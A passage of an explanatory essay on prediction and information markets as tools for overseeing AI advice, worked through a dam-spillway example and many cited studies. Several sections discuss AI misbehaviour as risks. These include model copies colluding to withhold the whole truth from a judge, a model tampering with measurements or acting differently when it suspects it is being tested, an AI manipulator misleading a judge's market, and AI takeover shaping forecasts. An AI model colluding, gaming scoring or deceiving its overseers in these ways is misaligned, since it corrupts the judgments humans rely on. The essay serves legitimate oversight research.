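0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49

on average. A logarithmic rule pays her best for reporting the average she expects, which is now her honest belief.

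Hiding her forecast from later forecasters wouldn't work as well. It would stop her from misleading them, but it would give her a reason to shift her answer towards what everyone believed at the start, because the last forecast would not reflect her evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues consider running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. They find that this design also needs enough independent evidence in the other market, and that it splits the information between two prices.

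### How many forecasters does it take?

Theorem 1 in Srinivasan and colleagues limits how much a false report can achieve. Let Δ be the difference between a forecaster's own belief and the last forecast she expects, on average, after misreporting her evidence. If k later forecasters each bring independent evidence, the size of Δ is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

η and δ describe the forecasters' evidence. Each piece of evidence that a forecaster might see has a probability of at least η, whether the true answer is yes or no. With η = 0.1, a single piece can favour one answer by at most nine to one. δ measures how informative the evidence is for the forecaster whose evidence is weakest. If δ were zero, her evidence would not depend on which answer was right.

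To keep Δ below a tolerance ε, the market needs

k ≥ log[((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) / 4ε] / (−log(1 − δ)).

If η = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and the tolerance is one percentage point, the expression in square brackets is 8.89/0.04, or about 222, and its natural logarithm is 5.40. Dividing by −log 0.9, which is 0.105, gives 51.3, so the market needs 52 later forecasters.

The result depends mostly on δ. For scale, the first column below shows how often a simple yes-or-no clue would need to be right to have each value of δ.

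| How often each clue is right | δ | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 11 |
| 72% | 0.1 | 52 |
| 57% | 0.01 | 538 |

With η = 0.1, δ cannot exceed 0.4, so 11 is the minimum at this tolerance. Allowing for stronger evidence increases the number of forecasters much less. If a single piece of evidence could favour one answer by 999 to 1, the number would rise from 52 to 97.

From this, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, or very nearly one, meaning that a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest can gain at most a small amount by lying. A further theorem gives a value of k at which she would strictly lose by lying. That value depends on how much the pieces of evidence she might have seen differ from each other, which the organiser may not know.

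The random ending raises the numbers further. Suppose the organiser wants about 50 scored forecasters on top of the 52 who get the flat fee. Following the paper's advice, she ends the market with probability 1/102 after each forecast. About 40% of such markets will end within the first 52 forecasts, so everyone gets the flat fee and nobody's accuracy counts. To bring this down to 9%, she would have to plan for about 550 forecasters per question. A water authority would struggle to find that many people with independent evidence about one spillway. (Copies of one AI model wouldn't count as independent.)

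### What the forecasters need to have in common

The theorems assume that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that everyone knows how reliable everyone else's evidence is. A later forecaster can then work out exactly what an earlier one saw from how far she moved the forecast. Suppose an engineer finds a crack that lowers her estimate of the plan's safety from 50% to 10%. If the others know how reliable her evidence is, they will start from 10%. If she expects them to discount it and move the forecast back to 45%, she does best by reporting 45%. In an ordinary market, she could still report 10%, because her score would depend on the truth rather than on later forecasts.

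The crack may also violate the assumption about η. If nobody could ever find such a crack in a safe structure, finding one has zero probability when the answer is yes, so η is zero and no number of later forecasters is enough. This is a real danger, because a liar could report 0% as if she had found proof, and forecasters who believed her would never move from zero, whatever they saw themselves. It is a problem for oversight because an overseer most needs to hear from people who have something close to proof.

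The later forecasters' evidence also has to be independent given the true answer. If all 52 of them run the same faulty flood model, they contribute roughly one piece of evidence between them. With k = 1 and the values used above, the formula limits Δ to 2.0, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Someone who spots the fault would then earn more by reporting the model's answer than by correcting it.

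Srinivasan and colleagues reply that proofs that ordinary markets produce honest forecasts need nearly the same assumptions. But the two designs fail differently when those assumptions are false. Traders in an ordinary market may withhold information or reveal it late, but the market still pays them according to the actual outcome. In a self-resolving market, payments depend on later forecasts, so a mistake that most later forecasters share affects the payments too.

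### Ninety percent, whatever the evidence

Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to report 90%, regardless of the evidence. The first forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 90% and earns 0.37. Everyone after her also reports 90% and earns nothing. If one of them honestly reports 20%, she loses 1.15, and the next forecaster earns 1.15 for moving the forecast back to 90%.

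Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the forecasts no longer depend on what anyone knows. Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate it, but they show that it pays zero to every scored forecaster except the first. Honest forecasting pays more, so forecasters who could choose as a group would choose it, but one who switched to honesty alone would take the loss of 1.15. A forecaster who would have to study flood records for a week before she had anything to report might also prefer zero. Srinivasan and colleagues leave accounting for this effort to future work.

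There is some evidence that people settle into dishonest equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a game that paid them according to each other's reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a control group on flat pay was more honest. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit. The players saw the possible payments in advance, had many rounds in which to learn, and could tell the truth without effort. In the newer design, by contrast, coordinating on false reports pays less than honesty.

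A careless payment rule can make things much worse. Suppose the organiser, to pay people sooner, scores each forecaster against the forecast made ten places later. The forecasters can then alternate between 0% and 100%. Each one reverses the previous forecast and agrees perfectly with the one ten places later, which earns her an infinite payment under the formula. Scoring everyone against one final forecast at an unpredictable time prevents this. The group could also swap the meanings of yes and no and earn as much as honest forecasters, though Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably consider this too hard to coordinate to be a practical concern.

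A chance of learning the truth would rule out the false 90%, at least in theory. Suppose all traders believe that the plan has a probability q of being safe. The organiser settles the contracts by the truth with probability a, and by the closing price otherwise. If everyone expects the closing price to be p, a Yes contract is worth

aq + (1 − a)p.

This equals p only when p = q, so the honest price is the only consistent one if there is any chance of a check, however small. Lehmann makes the related point that proper scoring rules still reward honesty if the organiser scores only a random fraction of the forecasts.

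The incentive can be very weak, however. Suppose Yes trades at 90 cents, a trader believes it should be 20, and nobody else will move the price. Selling one contract then earns the trader, on average, 70 cents times the chance of an audit. That is 7 cents if the chance is 10%, and 0.0007 cents at Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001%. The trader would expect to make the same amount if the organiser refunded all unaudited bets, as in the self-consulting market. Settling by a later price therefore improves on refunds only if later traders are likely to move the price towards the truth.

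### When later forecasters know more

Whether later forecasts can settle a market depends on the question. Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post by the investor Peter McCluskey, places questions on a scale. A market is pointless at one end, for questions like how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, because nobody expects later traders to be better informed. Ordinary markets work well at the other end, for questions like who will be president on a given date. Self-resolving markets suit questions in between, where evidence accumulates but never settles the matter.

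McCluskey's example is whether a social media site in spring 2020 should have suppressed claims that COVID came from a laboratory leak. Four years later the question was still open, but people had better evidence and analysis. A forecaster in 2020 who had to predict 2024's forecasts would have had reason to think carefully about what that evidence might show. The same reasoning could apply to the spillway if engineers keep inspecting it. It is harder to apply to questions such as how much risk the town should accept, because another year may bring more opinions but no more evidence.

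A 2021 trial of a similar payment rule supports the idea of paying people to predict the forecasts of better-informed forecasters. Lehmann reports that Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online participants ten forecasting tasks. Some received a flat payment, some earned more for being close to the truth, and some earned more for being close to the forecasts of a group of proven experts. Those paid to match the experts were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those paid for being close to the truth. But the experts' own pay depended on what happened, so the trial is good evidence that some people can be paid for matching a trusted forecast instead of the truth, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody's pay depends on the truth.

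An organiser who has k forecasters trusted to be honest could put them last, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. The incentives for earlier forecasters would then work backwards from these final forecasts. The judge and some of her colleagues could be among the trusted forecasters. But they would need enough independent evidence to overrule a misleading forecast, which is difficult for people who rely on the market because they know less than the traders.

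### Who makes the last forecast?

McCluskey criticised *Predictocracy* in 2008 and considers manipulation the main weakness of markets that settle by their own price. A manipulator can trade until the price reaches the level she wants. In a market with ground truth, other traders can profit by pushing the price back. Without ground truth, they have no reliable reward for doing so, and she may be able to keep the price at that level.

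He considers the design by Srinivasan and colleagues an important improvement. If M out of N forecasters push in the same direction, the chance that one of them makes the last forecast is M/N. Ten manipulators among 100 forecasters would distort the final payments 10% of the time. An organiser can make manipulation expensive by attracting more honest forecasters.

That estimate is too low if there are many manipulators, because they also influence the last forecaster, even if she is honest. In the theorems, every forecaster takes the earlier forecasts as honest. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, of whom 70 are honest and have clues that are right 72% of the time. About 50 of the honest forecasters push the forecast toward the right answer and 20 toward the wrong one, a net push of 30. The other 30 forecasters are manipulators who cancel this out by pretending to have seen clues for the wrong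 answer. An honest last forecaster would end up roughly where the market opened, and with a few more manipulators she would be confidently wrong. With only ten manipulators, the honest clues would easily outweigh the fake ones.

McCluskey also notes that the design assumes there will be honest forecasters. He finds this assumption reasonable if there is even a very small chance that the truth will settle the market, but less reasonable if the last forecast is certain to settle it. Overall, he thinks the design would probably improve prediction markets modestly, and he is moderately concerned that it would make them easier to manipulate.

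McCluskey would like to see such a market on whether AI will destroy humanity, though its prices would leave out part of the danger. If people learn more about the risk over the years, early forecasters have a reason to anticipate those discoveries. But if AI systems take over before anyone learns anything new, no later forecast will reflect the takeover, so traders have no reason to price that possibility. He thinks good incentives for some scenarios are still better than none.

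### A chain that ends in the truth

Some questions will be answered eventually, but too late to reward the forecaster. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes linking short-term forecasts into a chain. The post imagines an AI model that cares only about rewards it will receive within about a month. Its one-week forecasts are excellent because its developers could check them against events during training. Its three-month forecasts sound even more polished but are poor, because the developers could grade them only on how convincing they looked.

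To forecast an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows.

1. On 7 August, they ask the model what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will say on 7 October. They reward the August forecast according to how close it was to this answer.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to reward the September forecast.
4. On 7 November, they reward the October forecast according to the election result.

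In October, the model does best by giving its honest probability, because the election result will determine its reward. In September, its best prediction of the October forecast is its current honest probability, because if it expected its October forecast to be 60% on average, it would already have reason to believe 60%. The same argument applies in August. Each reward arrives within a month, but every forecast is still an estimate of the election result.

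If the model expects to make a mistake in October, its October self has every reason to avoid that mistake, as long as it can spot it equally well. Arun suggests explaining this to the model along with the rest of the setup. The procedure closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard training method that moves each estimate towards the next one, but its purpose is different. Arun assumes that the model can already forecast well. The procedure is meant to give it a reason to try, so Arun hopes that it would work even before any training.

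This solves two of the problems with self-resolving markets. It doesn't need a crowd of independent forecasters, and it rules out arbitrary agreement because the last forecast has to match something real. Arun points out that without that requirement, the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed.

Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model doesn't know enough to forecast the election well in October, the August forecast inherits that ignorance but doesn't add to it. Other errors build up. Suppose the model is rewarded by Brier's rule and also has a slight preference for optimistic answers, worth c times its forecast p. If it expects the next forecast to be m on average, it chooses p to minimise

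(p − m)² − cp,

which gives p = m + c/2. Every forecast in the chain therefore adds c/2. If c is 0.06 and the honest probability is 50%, the October forecast is 53%, the September one 56% and the August one 59%. With weekly steps the chain would have 13 forecasts, and the first would be 89%. Shorter steps bring rewards sooner but give a bias more chances to accumulate. Under a logarithmic rule, Arun notes, such a bias can grow exponentially.

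Training should reduce this kind of error, because each forecast misses the next by three points in the same direction and the model loses reward every time. The method is therefore safer after developers have run many complete chains than on its first use. Arun reports no experiments, so we don't know how quickly training would remove a bias, or whether it would do so before the bias did damage.

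The chain also depends on who controls the last reward. If the model expects misaligned AI systems to be in charge by November, its best October forecast is whatever those systems will reward, and its earlier forecasts will shift to match. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will be over well before any such takeover. A flawed measurement has a similar effect. Suppose developers ask which technique for detecting misaligned models will prove most effective, and measure this on models they have deliberately misaligned. The model will then forecast which technique does best on those test models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

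Developers also have to keep their promise to score each forecast against the next one. A model that suspects it is in a test, and that nobody will score its forecast, may go back to writing whatever looks good now. Arun warns against training other models to score well on these forecasts, since they could learn to tamper with the final measurement.

No event like an election will settle the dam official's question, but her own verdict could end the chain of forecasts. Each month the model would predict its next forecast, and after a year of study she would say whether she considers the plan safe. One year of her work would then be enough to reward a dozen forecasts, and the first would be available at the start. If the model could predict in January that a misleading argument would persuade her by December, its January forecast would already include her mistake.

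## Can a market reward the whole truth over a persuasive half of it?

An argument can mislead without containing anything false. A consultant who wants the official to reject the spillway plan can tell her that inspectors found cracks in the concrete, and leave out that the cracks are shallow. Someone else may know this and be willing to sell the information. But the official can't tell what the information is worth until she has read it, and by then she has no reason to pay.

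### Read first, then buy or forget

Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox and credit it to Kenneth Arrow. A person who has read a secret can't return it the way a shopper can leave a chair in the shop. A language model comes closer to returning it, because its operator can delete the text it has just read.

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, on this idea.

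1. A buyer model, acting for a person, posts a question and a budget.
2. Seller models search their documents and reply with priced offers. Each offer contains the passage itself.
3. The buyer model reads the passages and decides which to buy. The system erases the rest from its memory.
4. The buyer model can ask follow-up questions in the same way. It then writes an answer using only what it bought.

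The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Another model had written each of the 110 test questions from a particular passage, so at least one passage always answered it. GPT-4 bought that passage and nothing else 17 percentage points more often when it could read the offers than when it saw only titles. The gain was 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 improved mostly because it stopped buying unnecessary passages alongside the right one.

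These models are now several generations old, and they made some odd purchases. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 chose sensibly only if it first simulated an argument between a thorough buyer and a thrifty one. Llama 2 avoided cheap passages, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the offers affected all three models' choices.

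Rahaman and colleagues also found that, for the same spending, Llama 2 wrote better answers when it could read before buying. Without reading, its answers stopped improving after about $50 of play money. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with two human evaluators about as often as they agreed with each other. However, its instructions included a reference answer, which could come from asking GPT-4 the same question. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with the answers GPT-4 would give on its own, and an overseer who needs a market has no such reference answer.

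In these experiments, a search program chose the passages and a formula based on citation counts set the prices, so no seller tried to mislead anyone.

### Will the buyer really forget?

A program can keep a hidden copy of what it reads, so its promise to forget can't be relied on unless something enforces it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer that even its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Such an environment can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor's AI agent and an investor's AI agent negotiate inside one. If they reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said. The protection isn't perfect, since attackers have extracted secrets from these environments by, for example, measuring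 how long memory operations take.

Even with perfect forgetting, anyone who sees a purchase can still guess what the buyer read. An earlier post by Pallavi Sudhir, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, points out that people are more likely to buy proof that Bigfoot exists than proof that he doesn't.

Sellers also have to believe that the environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent in a simulated negotiation and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention each one disclosed.

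| What the model learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It isn't secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more guarded. Compared with the claim alone, a successful check made seven models more open and three less open. If sellers in a real market behaved like those three, proof that they could safely share what they had left out would make them less likely to share it.

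### Why the context goes unsold

Even if the official does forget, and the sellers trust her to, the consultant can still sell her only half of the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give numbers that fit the example of the cracks. The official initially estimates a 10% chance that the spillway would fail in a major flood. News of the cracks raises her estimate to 40%, and learning that they are shallow lowers it to 20%.

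Suppose she measures her forecast by a logarithmic score and pays for information according to how much it seems to improve that score. Once she has moved from p to q, the improvement she expects is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Learning about the cracks alone is worth 0.31 to her, while learning about both the cracks and their depth is worth 0.04. A consultant who knows both facts therefore earns more than seven times as much by hiding the depth. Reading before paying doesn't protect her, because she can read only what he offers.

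A suspicious official might work out what the consultant is hiding. Deep cracks would have raised her estimate to 50%, so if he had known they were deep, he would have told her. His silence suggests that they are shallow. As Schlegel and Sun mention, economists have shown that such reasoning can force sellers to disclose even unfavourable facts. But it only works if she knows that depth matters and that he has measured it, and a judge who knows much less than the seller often won't.

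### Asking the market what to buy

Whether to buy the crack report is itself a decision, and someone may have information that would help the buyer make it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh base their recursive inspection protocol on this idea.

1. The official's agent, a language model, reads the offers, including the crack report.
2. Before buying anything, it asks the market which offers to buy. A seller who has measured the cracks can now offer the measurements.
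3. It can ask about that offer too, for instance whether the measurements are genuine, and so on down to a fixed depth.
4. It settles the deepest purchase first and works back up. The official then decides with everything it bought.

The protocol gives someone other than the consultant a reason to supply the context. A simpler version, in which each purchase informs only the decision directly above it, fails in the following example.

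A diner can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is a little unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer two facts, "legumes are toxic" and "rice is unhealthy". When the agent asks which to buy, another seller offers a third, "boiling removes the toxins". In the simple version, the agent can use the fact about boiling to choose between the other two, but the diner no longer has that fact at dinner. The agent's best choice is then to buy only the warning about legumes, and the diner eats rice. In the recursive version, the agent keeps everything it buys and weighs each purchase by its effect on all later decisions, so it buys all three facts and the diner eats boiled legumes.

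Under this protocol, a buyer can use information offered to help with a decision only if she pays for it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that follows the same rule.

The theorem doesn't show that her final decision is the best one given everything on offer. In hindsight, she could always have made the same choice without paying for the advice. The theorem also takes the offers and their prices as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will measure the cracks or sell the result at a reasonable price. It assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly and that reading takes her no time or effort, but the order of a list swayed the buyers in the Information Bazaar.

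The protocol exists as working software in which bots answer the agent's questions, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments with it. Nobody has yet shown that a language model buys better information by asking the market what to buy.

### Waiting until everyone has spoken

The recursive protocol suits sellers who already have their information and only need to look it up. An AI model in training has to produce an answer to each question, which can take a lot of computation. For this case, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a marginal-value mechanism, which pays for each message according to how useful it looks at the end.

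Several copies of the same model take turns adding a message or saying nothing. After each message, the judge notes what she would now decide. When no copy has anything more to add, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each message improved her decision. The copy that wrote each message gets that amount, minus the cost of the message.

If the judge's decision is a forecast, that amount is what Srinivasan and colleagues would pay a forecaster for the same change, except that the judge's final belief replaces the last forecast. Ignoring costs, the messages about the spillway would earn the following amounts.

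| Message | Payment on immediate effect | Payment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The cracks, with the depth left for another copy to add | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The depth, added afterwards | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both facts at once | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the first copy mentions only the cracks, the next copy can earn 0.09 by adding their depth, and the first then loses 0.05. The first copy therefore does better by giving both facts at once.

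Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this as an extension of Hubinger's market making to decisions that aren't yes-or-no forecasts, but it also changes the incentives. Hubinger's trader earns its reward as soon as the forecast moves, and Hubinger wanted it to ignore what happened next. In their version, a copy has to foresee how later copies will respond, or the prospect of a correction won't deter it. Developers would therefore have to give up the safeguard that Hubinger hoped to get from myopia.

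The copies might also cooperate. Their payments add up to the total improvement that the judge sees at the end, so together they would earn 0.31 by stopping after the cracks and only 0.04 by telling her everything. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no limit on the number of copies, so that another can always enter and expose such an agreement. But the newcomer is a copy of the same model, so it might join the agreement instead.

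Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the copies don't cooperate and each correctly anticipates the others, the first gives an answer that no copy can profitably add to, and the rest say nothing. An addition doesn't count as profitable if a further reply would turn its initial gain into a loss. Among these answers, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to the judge after she has read it.

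That choice depends on the judge's opinion, and the proof assumes that she always updates her beliefs correctly. A real official might keep worrying about the cracks after learning that they are shallow, and so pay for the half-truth and penalise the correction. This is a serious gap in the proof, because Carro and colleagues' judges often sided with a false claim even after hearing both sides. Pallavi Sudhir lists training models on feedback from recursive information markets as current work, which might show how much the gap matters.

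### A true answer that costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want a mechanism that leads an AI to give a judge whatever information would be most useful according to everything the AI knows. The judge would then decide as she would if she knew all that the AI does, an ideal they call her extrapolated volition. The AI can't tell her everything, because she couldn't read it all.

They show with an example that the marginal-value mechanism doesn't achieve this. In terms of the dam, suppose the right decision is worth 1 to the official and the wrong one 0, and she currently leans towards rejecting the plan.

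1. A cheap message reports that the concrete passed a strength test. She would now approve.
2. A cheap reply points out that this kind of test often misses cracks. She would go back to rejecting.
3. A long study shows that the test is reliable for this kind of concrete. She would approve again, and the AI's full knowledge confirms that she should. But the study costs 100.

No copy will pay 100 to improve a decision that is worth at most 1. The first copy can foresee that someone will rebut the strength test and nobody will defend it, so it never mentions the test, and the official rejects a safe plan without hearing the argument for it.

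The same problem can keep a half-truth from being corrected. If measuring the cracks and explaining the result costs more than 0.09, no copy will add their depth, and the first copy keeps its 0.31. In general, an answer that costs little to attack and a lot to defend loses, whether or not it is true.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the official never loses more than it would cost to defend the right answer. This bound would not help her in their own example, because she can lose at most 1 and the defence costs 100. It would be more useful if a mistake about the dam could cost $500 million and the study cost $1 million.

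### Paying traders for their evidence

The marginal-value mechanism needs a judge who reads every message. A prediction market can run without one, but no one can learn about the cracks from its price of 20 cents. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as for accurate prices.

They start from a market maker that pays by the logarithmic rule. A number β sets how large the payments are, and β falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a trader changes the market's probability for the eventual outcome from q₁ to q₂, while her evidence reduces β from β₁ to β₂. She earns

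β₂ log q₂ − β₁ log q₁.

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so a trader profits from reducing β even if she leaves the price alone. In a market at 50%, evidence that cuts β from $100 to $90 earns her $6.93 whatever the answer. In a market at 90%, it earns her $1.05 if the answer is yes and $23.03 if it is no. That averages $3.25 if the price is right, so evidence earns most on average when the market is least sure. A trader who dislikes risk can submit evidence without betting and never lose money. A yes-or-no market that starts with β at $100 can cost its organiser at most about $69.

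Hossain and colleagues prove that if an outside event settles the market, a trader does best by giving her true probability and all her evidence. A consultant who knew about both the cracks and their depth should put the chance of failure at 20% and submit both facts.

The proof assumes that adding evidence never lowers the measured quality of a submission. For these markets, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring quality by how far the evidence moves a language model's beliefs, using the same formula by which the official valued the consultant's news. If the model reacts as the official did, the cracks alone score 0.31 and both facts together score 0.04. The consultant would again earn more by leaving out the depth, even if he bet honestly at 20%. If he could make two submissions, he would give the cracks first and the depth second, for a total of 0.40. He would then have disclosed both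 facts, but the organiser would credit him with nine times as much as for giving them at once. Comparing the model's beliefs only before the first piece of evidence and after the last would prevent this padding, but the half-truth could still score higher than the whole truth.

The market can also settle on the evidence itself, without later forecasts or an outside event. Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market on which of several AI models is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports the models that get it right. Once traders have submitted K questions, a lottery picks the winner, giving each model a chance proportional to

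exp(θ/τ),

where θ is the share of questions it got right. The organiser chooses τ, and a higher value makes the chances more equal.

A trader might hold back questions that hurt the model she has bet on. Hossain and colleagues prove that she can gain only a little by doing this if τ is large enough, but a large τ also makes the result close to a coin toss. Suppose two models compete over 1,000 questions, of which one trader holds 50. To keep her from shifting either model's chance of winning by more than one percentage point, τ has to be 2.5. At that value, a model that gets 90% of the questions right has only a 58% chance of beating one that gets 10% right.

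The price in such a market gives little information about which model is better. Hossain and colleagues respond that the organiser can ignore the lottery and count the correct answers, as long as traders have submitted their questions honestly. The market is then useful for the evidence it collects, but someone still has to interpret that evidence when the question is less clear-cut than a test score.

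Someone also has to keep out false, irrelevant and repeated evidence, especially when the evidence decides the outcome. A language model would do this, and traders could challenge its rulings by putting up money, which they would lose if the model upheld them. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the whole market then depends on this model. An overseer who doesn't yet trust AI judgment would need another way to check its rulings.

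When the market sells contracts instead of asking for probabilities, evidence also moves the price before anyone trades on it. If traders have bought 50 more Yes contracts than No contracts and β is $100, Yes costs 62 cents. Evidence that cuts β to $50 raises the price to 73 cents, even if the evidence favours No. In that case the price has moved the wrong way, though other traders can profit by correcting it.

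Hossain and colleagues offer proofs and algorithms but no trial with traders or models. They also assume that traders already have their evidence. A crew with a drill might need a week to find out how deep the cracks go, but they would be paid according to how uncertain the market's forecast was when they reported, regardless of what the drilling cost them.

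## Can someone with a stake in the answer push the price?

So far, most of the traders have cared only about what the market pays them. But a contractor who will earn $1 million if the official approves the spillway plan can afford to lose money in the market to get it approved.

Someone who wants a Yes could buy Yes contracts to raise the price and hope that people act on it. He could also try to influence the event itself, which here means getting the official to say yes, or gain control over whoever decides what the contracts pay. In an election market, these attacks target the traders, the voters and the exchange, respectively. In a self-consulting market, the last two both target the official, because the official's answer is the event and also settles the contracts.

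### Why a manipulator can make prices more accurate

The first example is a market that pays according to whether the spillway survives a flood. A Yes contract is worth 34 cents, but the contractor offers to buy 10,000 of them at 60 cents. Anyone who knows what the contract is worth can expect to make 26 cents on each one by selling to him, or $2,600 in all. A $2,000 flood study that nobody would have paid for is now a good investment, and the trader who commissions it pushes the price back down by selling.

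Hanson wrote *Rah Price Manipulators* in reply to a commentator who feared that coal and oil companies would corrupt markets on climate change. He expects a market that almost anyone can join to become more accurate when traders know that rich interests want to manipulate it.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put the argument into a standard model of trading. An informed trader hides her orders among those of people who trade for other reasons, and the market maker sees only the total. In the simplest version of the model, she expects a profit of

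½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ measures how uncertain the contract's value is and σᵤ how much the uninformed orders vary. If the uninformed orders vary twice as much, her profit doubles. The price is no less accurate, because she also trades twice as much. The extra profit can then pay for more research, which makes the price more accurate than before.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator wants the price close to a target that the other traders can't see. If they know he aims ten cents too high on average, they allow for it, and his average bias has no effect on the price. The part of his target that they can't predict works like extra uninformed orders, so it can improve accuracy on average.

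This result holds only if the traders on the other side have enough money to absorb his orders and a fair idea of which way he tends to push the price. The contracts must also eventually pay according to the truth, because otherwise selling to him at 60 cents is not a good deal.

The result is also about averages, and Hanson grants that a particular purchase can still move the price if others think the buyer may know something. A reader of the post asked how a well-informed insider can show that she isn't a manipulator if traders push the price back because they suspect one. An AI trader that knows more about dams than anyone else in the market would face the same problem, since less of its knowledge reaches the price when the others readily dismiss unexplained trades.

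### Manipulators in the laboratory

In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, students traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay, and half knew another, so together they could work out its value. In some sessions, part of the group earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation had no effect. But everyone knew that the manipulators wanted a higher price. Each manipulator also bore the cost of pushing the price up while all of them shared the benefit, so each had a reason to let the others do it.

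In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to guess the asset's value from the market. These observers are the closest thing in these experiments to a judge who consults prices. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value unrelated to the truth. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

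*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested a much stronger attack. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two times in three. One manipulator, active in 16 of the 20 rounds, knew the outcome and held a third of all the money. The experimenters ignored his trading losses and paid him only for how much the observers invested in the wrong outcome.

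The average price in each round had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that pooling all the clues would have produced when there was no manipulator, and 0.02 when there was one. The least experienced observers put more money on the wrong outcome than on the right one. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, so in most of those rounds the other traders earned nothing by opposing them.

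Two of Hanson and Oprea's conditions were only weakly met here. The manipulator had four times as much money as any other trader, and the others knew that he might be present but not which way he would push. This was only one group of eight traders, and Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulator. Even so, an AI system that knows whether a plan is safe and wants the judge to get it wrong would be in much the same position as this manipulator.

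The prices were uninformative, but the most successful observers learned from the unfilled orders by watching whether more people were offering to buy or to sell. They could do this because traders dealt directly with each other. In the dam market, an automatic market maker fills every order at once, so the official would have no unfilled orders to look at.

### Racetracks and elections

Field tests have mostly found that manipulated prices recover quickly. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. Each bet visibly shortened the odds on its horse, compared with a similar horse he didn't bet on. Other bettors would have backed the horse too if they had taken the bet as a sign of inside information, but the net effect on their betting was close to zero. Camerer (1996) had concluded in a working paper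 that these markets could not be manipulated. The published version is more careful and suggests that some bettors read information into the bets while others didn't.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied three election markets. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two researchers made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, using a digit of the previous day's stock index to choose which party to buy. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading. On average, half of the price change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when the researcher bought in two related markets at once, as a trader with real news would have done.

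In New York's betting markets between 1880 and 1944, party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 such accusations. The accompanying price changes mostly faded within days, though nobody can now tell which accusations were true.

The third case is less reassuring. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports pushed the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. The price returned to normal within minutes. But if the trader wanted publicity, the attack succeeded, because an investment of only about $20,000 led to coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000.

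The same could happen with a judge who looks at the price once. If the contractor knows when she will look, he only needs the price to be wrong at that moment. An average over several weeks would be harder to distort. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out the paradox that the more people trust a market's forecasts, the more a rich partisan gains by manipulating them.

### Five percentage points on 817 markets

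The largest field experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), found much more lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users mostly bet a play currency that they could then convert into charitable donations. They chose at random whether to raise a market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than the equivalent of $2.

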